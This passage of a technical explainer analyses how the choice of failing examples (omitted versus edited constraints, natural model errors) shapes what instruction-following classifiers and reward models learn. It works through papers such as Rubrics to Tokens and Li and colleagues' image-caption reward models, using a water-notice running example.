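Now imagine an ideal classifier that can tell perfectly whether a response satisfies the constraint but knows nothing else about it. It has to give all compliant responses the same score, p. If a share q of them has the label 1, their average loss is

−[ q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p) ]

This is lowest when p = q, so the best score for each group is simply the share of that group with the label 1:

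f(compliant) = b / (a + b)

f(violating) = (1 − b) / (2 − a − b)

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a compliant response scores 0.90 and a violating one 0.10. The labels contain errors, but the classifier still separates the two groups well. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.95, the scores are 0.54 and 0.20. The classifier then scores a compliant response barely above 0.5, even though it can detect that the response complies.

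The order of the scores is still correct, as it always is when b is greater than a. A developer who knew a and b could rescale the scores to 0 and 1. Without that correction, the constraint counts for less when a reward averages classifier scores with code checks. With scores of 0.54 and 0.20, making a curt notice friendly would raise the classifier score by 0.34, while adding a missing phone number would raise the code check's score by 1. During training, adding the phone number would therefore increase the reward about three times as much.

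Accidental compliance makes real classifiers more likely to rely on features of a response other than compliance. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.95, 1,000 omission negatives for c4 would include 800 friendly notices labelled as failures, while the classifier would also see 950 friendly notices labelled as successes. To reduce its loss further, it has to find some other difference between the two groups. For instance, notices written in response to a request for friendliness might have more exclamation marks. The classifier would then learn to recognise notices whose prompt asked for friendliness, and would give lower scores to friendly notices without such features.

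On automatic labels, a classifier that relies only on compliance can be right at most (1 + b − a) / 2 of the time, which is 90% in the first example and 57.5% in the second. Higher accuracy is a warning sign, because the classifier must then be using something other than compliance.

### How often models comply by accident

Formatting constraints come close to the favourable case. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested four small models on constraints such as using the JSON data format or only lower case. The models satisfied 60% to 90% of the constraints with the instruction and about 10% without it, sometimes by accident, as when a response happened to contain no commas. If equal numbers of responses generated with and without the instruction were labelled as passing and failing respectively,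 an ideal classifier would score compliant responses between 0.86 and 0.90 and violating ones between 0.10 and 0.31.

Constraints on content vary more in how specific they are. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini write articles from the task alone, then checked the articles against constraints left out of the prompt. Some constraints came from a single reference article and tended to be specific, such as naming a particular student organisation. Others described what two similar articles had in common and were more general.

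| Type of constraint | News | Stories | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, from one article | 23.4% | 30.1% | 18.9% |
| General, from two articles | 53.4% | 60.5% | 54.1% |

If b were 0.9, the news figures would give compliant responses a score of 0.79 for specific constraints and 0.63 for general ones.

These rates may even be too low for omission negatives, because the articles' prompts contained no constraints. When a developer withholds only one constraint, the others can lead the model to satisfy it anyway. Sharma and colleagues include a sample list of constraints for an article about a Greek festival. One requires a tone of warmth and joy, and another requires emphasis on the hosts' warm hospitality. A model that received only the second would probably still write warmly.

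Whether a response meets a withheld constraint by accident also depends on the task. Ren and colleagues' examples of soft constraints include a limit of 25 words and the use of the word "exuberant", both for a task that asks for the main emotion in a sentence. A model is unlikely to write "exuberant" by chance, but it could easily name an emotion in fewer than 25 words. An essay would almost never meet the same limit by accident.

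For prohibitions, the share of omission negatives that are real violations depends on how likely the forbidden item is to appear without the ban. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), two small models avoided "the" in 92.5% and 99.2% of responses when the prompt banned it. Almost any ordinary response contains "the", so a is close to 0 when the ban is omitted, and nearly every omission negative is a real violation.

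*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested one-word answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with prompts such as asking for the capital of France while forbidding "Paris". Rana calculated the probability of the forbidden word without the ban (1 − a) and counted violations under the ban (1 − b). Under the ban, 44% of answers still contained the word when its probability without the ban was at least 80%, compared with 5% when that probability was below 20%.

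In that low range, the ban had almost no effect on average. It lowered the word's probability by 0.02 on 942 prompts but raised it by 0.41 on the other 62, apparently because naming a word can prime a model to produce it. If this happens often enough, b falls below a, and an ideal classifier would score violating responses higher than compliant ones. With a = 0.98 and b = 0.95, for example, it would give violating responses 0.71 and compliant ones 0.49. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models probably handle such bans better.

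### Three constraints on the water notice

In the table below, b is 98% for c2 and c3, the success rate Vasileva measured for including and avoiding words. The other values of a and b are assumptions.

| Constraint | a | b | Score if compliant | Score if violating | Real violations in 1,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2: include 555-0142 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| c3: no "unfortunately" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20 |
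| c4: friendly tone | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 200 |

Omitting c2 almost always produces a response that violates it, because a model can't guess the phone number if it appears nowhere else in the prompt. If the manager had also pasted in a sample notice containing the number, the model might still include it.

The method fails for c3. If 98% of notices avoid "unfortunately" without any instruction, 1,000 omission negatives contain about 20 real violations and 980 compliant notices mislabeled as violations. If b is also 0.98, the positives contain violations at the same rate, so the labels carry no information about the constraint. Even if the model always obeyed the ban when instructed, the classifier would have only about 20 violations to learn from. A program could keep only the real violations, but the developer would then need about 50,000 responses to collect 1,000 of them, as many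 as with natural failures. Inserting the word into a finished notice produces a violation every time.

The problem with c4 is harder to fix, because no program can pick out the 200 unfriendly notices. These notices may also be only slightly unfriendly, since nobody asked the model to be curt. The value of a depends on the model and the task. Chat assistants tend to be friendly by default, so a could well be higher than 0.8.

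A developer can estimate a before making any negatives. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEQUOR* to choose constraints for a test of long conversations, because a constraint that models satisfy by default makes a poor test. Four small models responded to 100 tasks without the constraint, and three larger models judged whether the responses violated it. The researchers kept the constraint only if each judge found violations in at least 70% of the responses, which limits a to about 0.3. If b is 0.9, an ideal classifier would score compliant responses at least 0.75 and violating ones at most 0.13.

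Of the three constraints, only c2 would pass that filter. A developer who still wanted a classifier for c3 and c4 would have to edit responses or check each one after generation.

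## Rubrics to Tokens: a classifier trained on both kinds of failing response

*Rubrics to Tokens*, from April 2026, describes a system for training language models by reinforcement learning, built by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba and three other institutions. The system uses failing responses made by minimal edits and by omitting constraints, and labels every response after generation. Its token-level relevance classifier directs the reward towards particular words.

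### One reward for a whole response

Reinforcement learning usually gives each response a single reward and applies it to every token. Suppose one water notice lacks the phone number and another contains "unfortunately", but each meets the other three of its four constraints. If the reward is the share of constraints met, both notices get 0.75, although they failed in different ways. If the reward is all-or-nothing, both get 0, and a weak model may rarely get a higher reward.

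Training on a single reward can also reinforce text that breaks a criterion or discourage text that meets one. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared each response's overall advantage (its reward relative to the rest of its group) with the credit it earned on each criterion. In as many as 54.6% of responses to medical questions, the two had opposite signs for at least one criterion.

*Rubrics to Tokens* uses a program to check each hard constraint and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each soft one. The classifier then estimates which tokens each verdict concerns. It receives the constraint and the response, but not the task or the verdict.

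### The training data

The researchers started with 22,656 examples from Tulu-3, a collection of instructions and responses for training chat models, and all 16,969 examples from HiR-16K, a collection of instructions with constraints. Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 wrote responses to the HiR-16K instructions.

They then made negatives for randomly drawn instructions. GPT-5.2 wrote the edited negatives, using the rewriting prompt described earlier, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the omission negatives. The researchers used edits to teach the classifier "fine-grained distinctions" and omission to supply "organic and natural negative examples". They claim only that a response will "probably" fail a constraint omitted from its prompt.

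The training set has 62,714 samples. The paper does not report how many are negatives, or how many negatives came from each method. The two collections hold 39,625 examples, so the set would contain 23,089 negatives if each example supplied one positive, but only 6,120 if each HiR-16K instruction supplied two, one from Gemini-3-Pro and one from DeepSeek-V3.

The omission negatives come from the same prompt template as ordinary responses, with one constraint deleted from its list. The template asks for a detailed explanation and warns against brief answers, so a water notice written without c1 would very likely exceed 60 words and fail the constraint. But the template presents the question separately from the list, so if the question itself mentions the deleted constraint, the response may still satisfy it.

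### Labelling the tokens

A language model, which the paper doesn't name, labels the tokens in three steps:

1. Decide whether the constraint is global or local. A global constraint applies to the response as a whole, and includes requirements on tone, length, format or how often something occurs. A local constraint concerns a specific element, such as a phrase.
2. If the constraint is local, decide whether it requires the element or forbids it.
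3. Copy out the exact passages that contain the element, if there are any.

For a local constraint, the tokens in the copied passages get the label 1 and all others get 0. For a global constraint, every token gets 1. The water notice would therefore have these labels:

| Constraint | Type | Compliant notice | Violating notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1: at most 60 words | Global | Every token 1 | Every token 1 |
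| c2: include 555-0142 | Local, required | Number 1, the rest 0 | Every token 0 |
| c3: no "unfortunately" | Local, forbidden | Every token 0 | "unfortunately" 1, the rest 0 |
| c4: friendly tone | Global | Every token 1 | Every token 1 |

The real labels may be less precise, because the labelling prompt specifies complete phrases or sentences. The model might copy "call us on 555-0142" rather than just the number.

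Because responses are labelled after they are generated, accidental compliance does not by itself produce a wrong label. Suppose Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes a notice without having received c3 and happens to avoid "unfortunately". The method of Ren and colleagues would label that notice a failure. In Rubrics to Tokens, the labelling model finds no forbidden word and correctly gives every token a 0. The developer gets one fewer negative than intended but can still train on the example. The same applies when an edit fails to break its constraint.

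Any label errors must instead come from the labelling model, whose accuracy the paper doesn't report. In one published example, the constraint is to state that human greenhouse gas emissions are the main cause of recent global warming, and the failing response attributes the warming to changes in solar activity. The scheme would give every token a 0 because the required statement is absent, yet the trained classifier gives high scores to the sentence about solar activity. This helps in practice, since the penalty then falls on the false sentence, but it suggests that either the labels or the classifier didn't follow the scheme consistently.

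### What a negative can teach under these labels

For global constraints, a negative adds almost nothing. A friendly notice and a curt one have identical labels under c4, so the classifier can learn the right answer from the wording of the constraint alone. The difficulty of getting unfriendly notices by omitting the constraint therefore doesn't matter, but only because this classifier doesn't learn what friendliness is, and DeepSeek-V3 has to judge it instead.

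Even when a failure is obvious, the classifier may not locate it. In another published example, a response that should be entirely in capitals switches to lower case partway through, and the classifier marks every token as relevant, including the correct capitals.

For required elements, negatives train the classifier to ignore text that only resembles the element. An omission negative for c2 will usually contain no phone number. An edited negative can be harder to classify, because it might invite readers to phone without giving the number, or give a number with one wrong digit.

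However, a wrong digit can create conflicting labels. The classifiers are built on language models that process text from left to right, and the paper mentions no change to this, so a token's score would depend only on that token and the text before it. If two notices are identical up to the last digit of the number, the classifier has the same input at every earlier digit, but those digits are labeled 1 in the compliant notice and 0 in the edited one. With equal numbers of compliant and edited notices, the loss is lowest when the classifier scores those digits at 0.5.

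The classifier needs negatives most for prohibitions, because only a response that violates a prohibition contains a relevant token. Trained only on compliant responses, it could return 0 for every token under every prohibition with no loss. Omitting a prohibition rarely produces a violation when models already tend to avoid the forbidden word, as with c3, so the classifier has to learn such prohibitions mainly from edited negatives.

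### Training the classifier

The researchers trained two classifiers, one from Qwen3-4B-Base and one from Llama3.2-3B-Base. Each has an added output layer that converts the model's internal state at token t into a number, ŝₜ, and then into a relevance score between 0 and 1:

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−ŝₜ))

Training minimises the token-level cross-entropy given earlier, averaged over the tokens of the response but not those of the prompt. This average gives a single forbidden word little weight. In a 60-token notice where only "unfortunately" has the label 1, a classifier that returns 0.01 for every token, and so misses the violation, has a loss of 0.087. One that returns 0.99 for the forbidden word and 0.01 for the rest has a loss of 0.010. In a 600-token response, the difference is about a tenth as large. Under a global constraint, a classifier that returns 0.01 for every token has a loss of 4.61.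 The examples that most need a negative therefore contribute some of the smallest penalties, which is another reason to include many of them.

### From relevance scores to rewards

During reinforcement learning, the system combines the classifier's scores with the verdicts. Let sₖ be +1 if the response satisfies constraint k and −1 if it doesn't, and let pₖₜ be the relevance of token t to that constraint. The token's reward is

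rₖₜ = sₖ · pₖₜ

Relevant tokens thus get a positive reward when the constraint holds and a negative one when it fails. The system then subtracts the mean of these rewards within the response, μₖ, and divides by their standard deviation, σₖ. It averages the results over all n constraints and adds half of that average to the response's ordinary advantage, A_res:

Aₜ = A_res + 0.5 · (1/n) · Σₖ (rₖₜ − μₖ) / σₖ

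Take a 50-token notice that includes the phone number, which occupies five tokens, and also the word "unfortunately", which occupies one. Suppose that the classifier is perfect, that c1 and c4 contribute nothing because all their tokens are equally relevant, and that the notice has an ordinary advantage of −1:

| Tokens | From c2 | From c3 | Average over four constraints | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
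| Phone number | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| "unfortunately" | −0.33 | −7.00 | −1.83 | −1.92 |
| All others | −0.33 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −1.02 |

Ordinary GRPO would give every token an advantage of −1. Here, training discourages the forbidden word about three times as strongly as the phone number.

The method can't do the same for a missing element. If the notice lacks the phone number, a perfect classifier returns 0 for every token under c2, so every token reward is also 0. Only the ordinary advantage can penalise the omission.

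### When all the scores are nearly equal

The researchers argue that this normalisation neutralises constraints to which all tokens are equally relevant or irrelevant. If the scores are exactly equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and the software has to treat the result as zero. But a trained classifier will seldom return exactly equal scores, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences.

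Suppose the 50-token notice is friendly, and the classifier gives 49 tokens a relevance of 0.98 for c4 and one token 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.0014. After normalisation, the 0.99 token gets +7.00, as large as the figure for "unfortunately", although the difference in score is only 0.01 and probably means nothing. Shrinking that difference further wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink with it. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the general upper limit on normalised values in GRPO, which is √(G − 1) for a group of G values, or 7 for a group of 50.

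Versions of GRPO often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The formula in *Rubrics to Tokens* has none, though the released code may add one. A constant of 0.000001 would leave the odd token's value at almost exactly 7. A constant of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.10, while "unfortunately" would still get −4.08 under c3.

Research on ordinary GRPO, which normalises across responses instead of tokens, indicates that this kind of noise can matter. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy, but made little difference when they were exact and binary. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a normalised update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

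Leaving out the division is also risky. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. The model used the right format 76% of the time after ordinary GRPO, but never after GRPO without the division.

*Rubrics to Tokens* also tried normalising over the tokens of all the responses in a group. If some responses meet a global constraint and others fail it, their token rewards lie near +1 and −1, so the standard deviation is large and tiny differences stay tiny. But long responses contribute more tokens, so they dominate the mean and standard deviation applied to short ones. Normalising within each response gave better results for all three models on every measure except one, so any noise it amplified evidently did less harm than normalising across the group.

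### Gains over response-level rewards

The three models were Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained each with two kinds of response-level reward (all-or-nothing and the share of constraints met), both with and without the token-level rewards. They then tested instruction following on IFEval, IFBench, MulDimIF and AdvancedIF.

Adding token-level rewards raised the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint by an average of 2.50 percentage points, and the share of individual constraints it met by 1.64 points. The classifier increased the computing time for training by only 8.5%.

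Token-level rewards produced an average gain by prompt of 1.85 points when added to the all-or-nothing reward and 3.16 points when added to the share of constraints met. Part of the second gain comes from an unusually weak baseline. Llama's training became unstable when the share of constraints met was its only reward, and the version with token-level rewards beat it by 9.41 points on MulDimIF. Comparing the better result with token-level rewards to the better result without them, for each model and test, gives an average gain of 1.82 points. The benefit is modest but looks real, since the result with token-level rewards was higher in every one of these comparisons.

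A further experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct changed how the system weighted tokens. One version gave each token a random weight, and another gave all tokens equal weight, which amounts to having no token-level reward. A third used a classifier trained on "greedy" labels, for which the labelling model just extracted the passages most relevant to a constraint, without first deciding whether it was global or local. These are the shares of prompts on which the model met every constraint:

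| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4% | 33.0% | 61.8% | 46.5% | 52.9% |
| Equal | 83.0% | 33.0% | 74.3% | 47.3% | 59.4% |
| Classifier, greedy labels | 85.0% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| Classifier, full labelling scheme | 85.2% | 34.7% | 76.8% | 47.5% | 61.0% |

The classifier trained on greedy labels did no better on average than equal weights, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the labelling scheme. Random weights did much worse than equal ones, and left the model's IFEval score 13 points below where it had started. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled their own system's weights among the tokens, the average score was also lower than with equal weights, by 7.2 points. Sending credit to the wrong tokens is evidently worse than spreading it evenly, so the classifier's accuracy matters.

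The researchers also tried multiplying the token-level reward by values between 0 and 1, and 0.5 worked best. They think larger values made the model over-correct individual tokens. Amplified noise from nearly equal scores could have had the same effect.

### Finding relevant tokens without negatives

Two later systems locate relevant tokens without a trained classifier, so they need no negatives. *CoRT*, from July 2026, takes a finished response and has the language model calculate its probability with and without the criteria in the prompt. Tokens whose probability changes most get more of the credit or blame. This applies the idea of withholding constraints to scoring an existing response instead of writing a new one. *CoRT* improved on response-level GRPO by 4.4 points on average and was competitive with methods that train a separate model to score tokens.

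Zhu and colleagues make the comparison separately for each criterion. For every position in the response, they measure how much adding the criterion to the prompt changes the model's predictions for the next token. They then convert this change, dₜ, into a weight:

wₜ = T · exp(β · dₜ) / Σⱼ exp(β · dⱼ)

T is the number of tokens in the response, and β controls how strongly the weights favour the most affected tokens. If every dₜ is equal, every weight is exactly 1, and nearly equal values give weights close to 1. With β at 5, the setting for medical questions, a difference of 0.01 changes a weight by only about 5%. The method therefore doesn't magnify small differences as dividing by a standard deviation would.

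On seven medical and scientific tests, a model trained this way scored 64.5% on average, compared with 60.7% for *CoRT* and 60.3% for response-level rewards. Zhu and colleagues also object that separately trained relevance models need extra supervision and computing power. But they compared their method with seven others, not including *Rubrics to Tokens*, so their results don't show which approach finds violations more accurately.

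### Two kinds of negative, never tested apart

*Rubrics to Tokens* doesn't report the classifier's accuracy or an experiment that removes one kind of negative. Its example responses cover only four constraints. The benchmark gains show that the relevance scores were useful overall, but not how much either kind of negative contributed. Much of the gain could have come from the positives, which are enough to teach the classifier to recognise a required element.

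The data wouldn't allow a fair comparison of the two methods anyway, because a different model wrote each kind of negative. If a classifier trained on the edited negatives did better than one trained on the omission negatives, the reason could be the method, or that GPT-5.2 is a far stronger writer than Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

The difference in authorship could also give the classifier shortcuts. When a constraint requires some element, most of the omission negatives contain no relevant tokens, so the classifier could learn to give low scores to anything in the style of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers later trained that model and two others, so the classifier had to score its responses. Normalisation would hide part of this problem, because lowering all of a response's scores by the same factor doesn't change the normalised values.

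It would not correct a shortcut that involves particular words. Models seldom use some words, such as "unfortunately" in a water notice, so nearly all the violations involving them in the training data would be GPT-5.2's insertions. If these insertions often fit awkwardly into their sentences, the classifier could learn to flag awkward words and miss a forbidden word that another model had used naturally.

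## Why the source of the negatives decides what the classifier learns

A training set doesn't mark which difference between the positives and the negatives is the violation, so a classifier learns from every difference that helps separate them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that the source of the rejected responses determines "which distinctions the reward model can learn".

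### What training rewards

Take one constraint. Let p(o) be the probability of drawing response o at random from the source of the positives, and q(o) the probability of drawing it from the source of the negatives. With equal numbers of each, a response-level classifier has the lowest cross-entropy when

f(o) = p(o) / [p(o) + q(o)]

A notice that is three times as likely to appear among the positives as among the negatives should therefore get a score of 0.75, whether the reason is its friendly tone or its punctuation. The earlier calculation for accidental compliance was a special case in which the classifier could detect only compliance.

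Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, proved a matching result for reward models trained on pairs. In their Proposition 1, the best score for a response o to a prompt x is

s*(x, o) = (1/β) · log [ p(o | x) / q(o | x) ] + C

Here β is a constant that scales the scores inside the loss, and C is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The proof compares two responses, a and b. Suppose a makes up 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, and b the reverse. Then a is preferred and b rejected in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of random comparisons, and the opposite happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. So a is preferred in 64 of every 68 comparisons between the two, or 94%. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a is preferred equals that share. With β = 1, a's score is then higher than b's by log 16, or 2.77, which is the difference between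 their log ratios, log 4 and log ¼.

The result rests on three assumptions:

- The model can give any response any score.
- Every response that can occur among the positives can also occur among the negatives, and the reverse.
- Each comparison pairs a positive with an independently drawn negative.

The third assumption fails when a reward model compares an edited negative with its own original. Li and colleagues compare each positive in a batch of eight pairs with all eight negatives, so the formula covers seven-eighths of their comparisons. The other eighth compare a negative with its original, which shifts the best scores somewhat. If every edit in the example turned a into b or b into a, the lead would be log 11 instead of log 16.

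The second assumption fails whenever the labels for a constraint have no errors. If no positive contains "unfortunately", the ratio is 0 for every notice that contains it, and an ideal classifier rejects all of those notices, whatever else they contain. Shortcuts do harm because real classifiers detect violations imperfectly, so they also rely on other cues.

Two sets can also match on a feature overall but differ in how it combines with another feature. Li and colleagues give a numerical example that fits the water notices. Suppose half the notices in each set concern repairs and half concern inspections. Among the positives, 80% of repair notices are short and 80% of inspection notices are long. Among the negatives, 80% of repair notices are long and 80% of inspection notices are short. Half the notices in each set are therefore short, so length alone can't separate positives from negatives.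 But a short repair notice is four times as likely to be a positive as a negative, and a long repair notice is four times as likely to be a negative.

Their Corollary 1 covers a linear head, which scores a response with a weighted sum of features that a fixed model extracts from it. With a standard penalty on large weights, the best weights are proportional to an average, over the training pairs, of the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. Pairs that the head is still likely to rank wrongly count for more in this average. Two sets of negatives with the same kinds of edits in different proportions will therefore generally produce different heads.

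### An invented example

Suppose a classifier picks up a curt tone in 80% of the notices that fail c4 and in 20% of those that meet it. An editing model made the negatives, and signs of its style appear in 90% of them but only 10% of the positives. If the two cues are independent within each set, their ratios multiply. Now the classifier has to judge a natural failure, where it picks up the curt tone but the editing model's style is absent. The odds of failure are

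(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.44

This is a failure probability of 0.31, so the notice would pass. If the signs were equally common in both sets, the second ratio would be 1, so the odds would be 4 and the failure probability 0.80.

Suppose instead that the negatives come from omitting the constraint, and that the only other cue is a weak one. Short notices make up 60% of the negatives and 40% of the positives. For a long natural failure with a detectably curt tone, the odds are

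(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.67

and the failure probability is 0.73. The length cue lowers it a little, but the notice still fails.

An ordinary test could easily miss the problem with the edited negatives. The classifier trained on them would be right 90% of the time on new edits by the same model, because it would rely on the editing model's style whenever the two cues disagreed. The classifier trained on omission negatives would be right only 80% of the time on new data of the kind it was trained on. Yet with a threshold of 0.5, the first would catch none of the natural failures that lack the signs, while the second would catch 80% of natural failures.

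Part of the problem is the threshold. When none of the responses show the signs, the first classifier still ranks them sensibly, giving a failure probability of 0.31 if it detects a curt tone and 0.03 if it doesn't. The ranking becomes unreliable when only some responses show the signs. A friendly notice that resembled the editing model's style would get 0.69, more than twice the 0.31 for a curt notice without the signs.

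These numbers are invented and can't be used to rank the two methods. A script that deletes a phone number adds no writing style that a classifier could learn to detect. Negatives made by omitting the constraint can also contain a strong cue, for example if the positives often repeat the constraint's wording and the negatives never do. Some of these negatives would also satisfy the constraint by accident, which the example ignores.

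### Tests with image captions

Li and colleagues tested the argument on a reward model for text about images. The reward model was a linear head on Qwen3-VL, an image-and-text model whose own parameters stayed fixed. On the 2-billion-parameter version, the head had just 2,048 weights. The positives were human-written captions for web images. A script made most of the negatives by changing something in those captions, such as turning a red fence blue, and produced 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds.

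The largest version of the head trained on these simple edits scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses about an image. GPT-4o scored 65.8%. In a comparison using 15,000 pairs from each source, the small head scored 3 to 4 points higher on the main categories of a similar test, Multimodal RewardBench, when trained on edited captions than when trained on curated preference pairs. However, the captions were longer than the curated responses, so they gave the head more than twice as much text to train on.

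#### Negatives about something else

The researchers also trained all the parameters of the small model using the caption of a different image as the negative. The model learned to pick the right caption in 99% of pairs, but its score on Multimodal RewardBench fell from 56.3% to 55.9%. The same kind of training with edited captions as negatives instead raised the score from 56.3% to 58.2%.

A caption of another image is usually wrong about everything, so a classifier can reject it by checking only the topic. Li and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which 90% of captions are accurate, whatever their topic. Captions borrowed from other images are accurate just as often, so accuracy cancels out of the ratio. Negatives can instead be made by editing accurate captions to be inaccurate, and inaccurate ones to be accurate, while keeping the topic the same. The accurate version is then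 ahead by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, even though a tenth of the originals were wrong. Similarly, if the negatives for c4 were replies to unrelated requests, a classifier could succeed by recognising water notices.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a text-only study, *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut mathematical web pages in two and trained a reward model to prefer each opening's true continuation over continuations of other openings. When cuts could fall in the middle of a sentence, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models for text, rose by as much as 7.7 points. When cuts had to fall between sentences, the largest gain was 0.8 points. They attribute the difference to the negatives. The first method often kept neighbouring passages of the same page together, which made the wrong continuations plausible, while the second mostly mixed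 unrelated pages. They didn't test this explanation separately, and cutting mid-sentence also changes the task in other ways.

#### Negatives by a different author

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained the head to prefer human captions over Qwen3-VL's own captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%. They concluded that the head had learned to tell human writing from model writing, which lowered its accuracy on a benchmark where models wrote both responses.

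When the positives were instead the model's own captions and the negatives were edited copies of them, the score was 68.9%, the same as with edited human captions. So model-written text did not lower the score when it was used for both positives and negatives. The two experiments differ in more than authorship, since only the second deliberately introduced errors. But the result is still a reason for caution about any training set in which one model writes most of the negatives and others write the positives, as in *Rubrics to Tokens*.

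#### Different edits, similar scores

The researchers next grouped the edited captions by how much each edit changed the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and a second on a quarter with almost no drop. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the first head scored 59.7% and the second 60.3%. On the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, which test whether a model prefers the response with fewer invented details, the first scored 72.0% and the second 78.4%. The first head did better on reasoning, scoring 63.4% against 56.8%, though that part has only 317 pairs.

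The split probably depended as much on the position of the edits as on their content. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, and in 43% of pairs the edit came after those. Even so, the same script made all the edits, and selecting different ones was enough to change what the head could judge.

Length had a less predictable effect. About two-thirds of the edits kept the caption's length, and the rest made the negatives slightly shorter overall. The head on the 2-billion-parameter model nevertheless gave higher scores to shorter responses, with a correlation of −0.57 between score and length, while the head on the 8-billion-parameter model gave higher scores to longer ones, with a correlation of +0.44. On one length-sensitive part of Multimodal RewardBench, the smaller model scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%. The underlying model's features therefore also affect what the classifier learns.

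#### Learning from a model's own errors

The last experiment came closest to training on natural failures. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write 16 responses to each prompt, used automatic checks to label them as right or wrong, and trained the head on 3,462 pairs of a right and a wrong response. Then they had various heads choose one of 16 captions per image, and measured how often the chosen caption mentioned an object that wasn't there. These are averages over two sets of images and two sizes of caption-writing model:

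| How the caption was chosen | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| At random | 39% |
| No choice: one caption, always taking the likeliest next token | 37% |
| Head trained on human against model captions | 42% |
| Head trained on edited captions (8 billion parameters) | 40% |
| Head trained on the model's own errors | 32% |
| Best possible choice | 8% |

The head trained on the model's own errors reduced invented objects by 5.1 points compared with the single caption (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). On one set of images, a version trained without any pairs from that set still reduced invented objects by 4.1 points.

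Yet the same head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the head trained on edits. The paper's abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark, but on the reasoning part of a third benchmark the head scored slightly higher, at 53.9% against 53.3%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a head trained on edits first and then on the model's own errors avoided the drop on VL-RewardBench, scoring 69.0% compared with 61.6% for one trained on the errors alone.

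Another test helps explain why the head trained on edits chose captions no better than chance. Li and colleagues added copies of the model's captions, each with a single inserted error, to the candidates. Every head ranked at least 93% of the originals above their faulty copies, but the difference in score was small compared with the spread among the 16 real captions. The heads could detect an error when two captions were otherwise identical, but they couldn't identify which of several separately written captions had the fewest mistakes, a comparison their training had never included.

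This result favours natural failures, but the comparison wasn't entirely even. The same check labelled the training captions and measured the outcome, so the head may have learned to avoid certain objects rather than to be more accurate in general. Question-answering pairs also made up 70% of the new training set.

### How far the caption results carry over

The density-ratio argument doesn't depend on images and applies to text classifiers too, but the effects may differ in size. Most of these experiments used a frozen model with a linear head, a ranking loss and a single training run. Developers of instruction-following classifiers usually train all the parameters, and a response-level classifier also has to learn a threshold. Training all the parameters could make a classifier better at detecting violations, and so less dependent on shortcuts, but it could also let the classifier pick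 up subtler traces of how the negatives were made.

The kind of mistake also differs, because none of these experiments involved a missing element, such as the phone number in c2. An invented object in a caption is like an inserted forbidden word, since in both cases a specific piece of text is wrong.

### Injected errors and a model's own errors in text

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort tests of hallucination detectors by where the errors come from. Natural errors arise in ordinary use, while synthetic errors are inserted on purpose. Semi-natural errors are made by a model under conditions that researchers have arranged to make errors likely, for instance by withholding the context needed to answer a question. Under this scheme, edited negatives are synthetic and omission negatives are semi-natural. Belikova and Rykov warn that success on synthetic errors may not carry over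 to natural ones, but they don't test this.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this on text alone in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models to solve four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

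To test a model, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and checked whether the model's next step was the admission. Some of the errors were injected. Others were natural ones, made by a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions. These are the shares of errors that the models recognised:

| Model and task | Injected errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
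| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Wu and colleagues think the gap in multiplication comes from context, because a model makes a particular mistake at a point where it is prone to make it, while the injected mistakes fell at random. Poor imitation of the natural errors doesn't explain the gap. When they drew 10,000 injected errors for each of 100 natural ones, at least 95% of the natural errors appeared among them, digit for digit.

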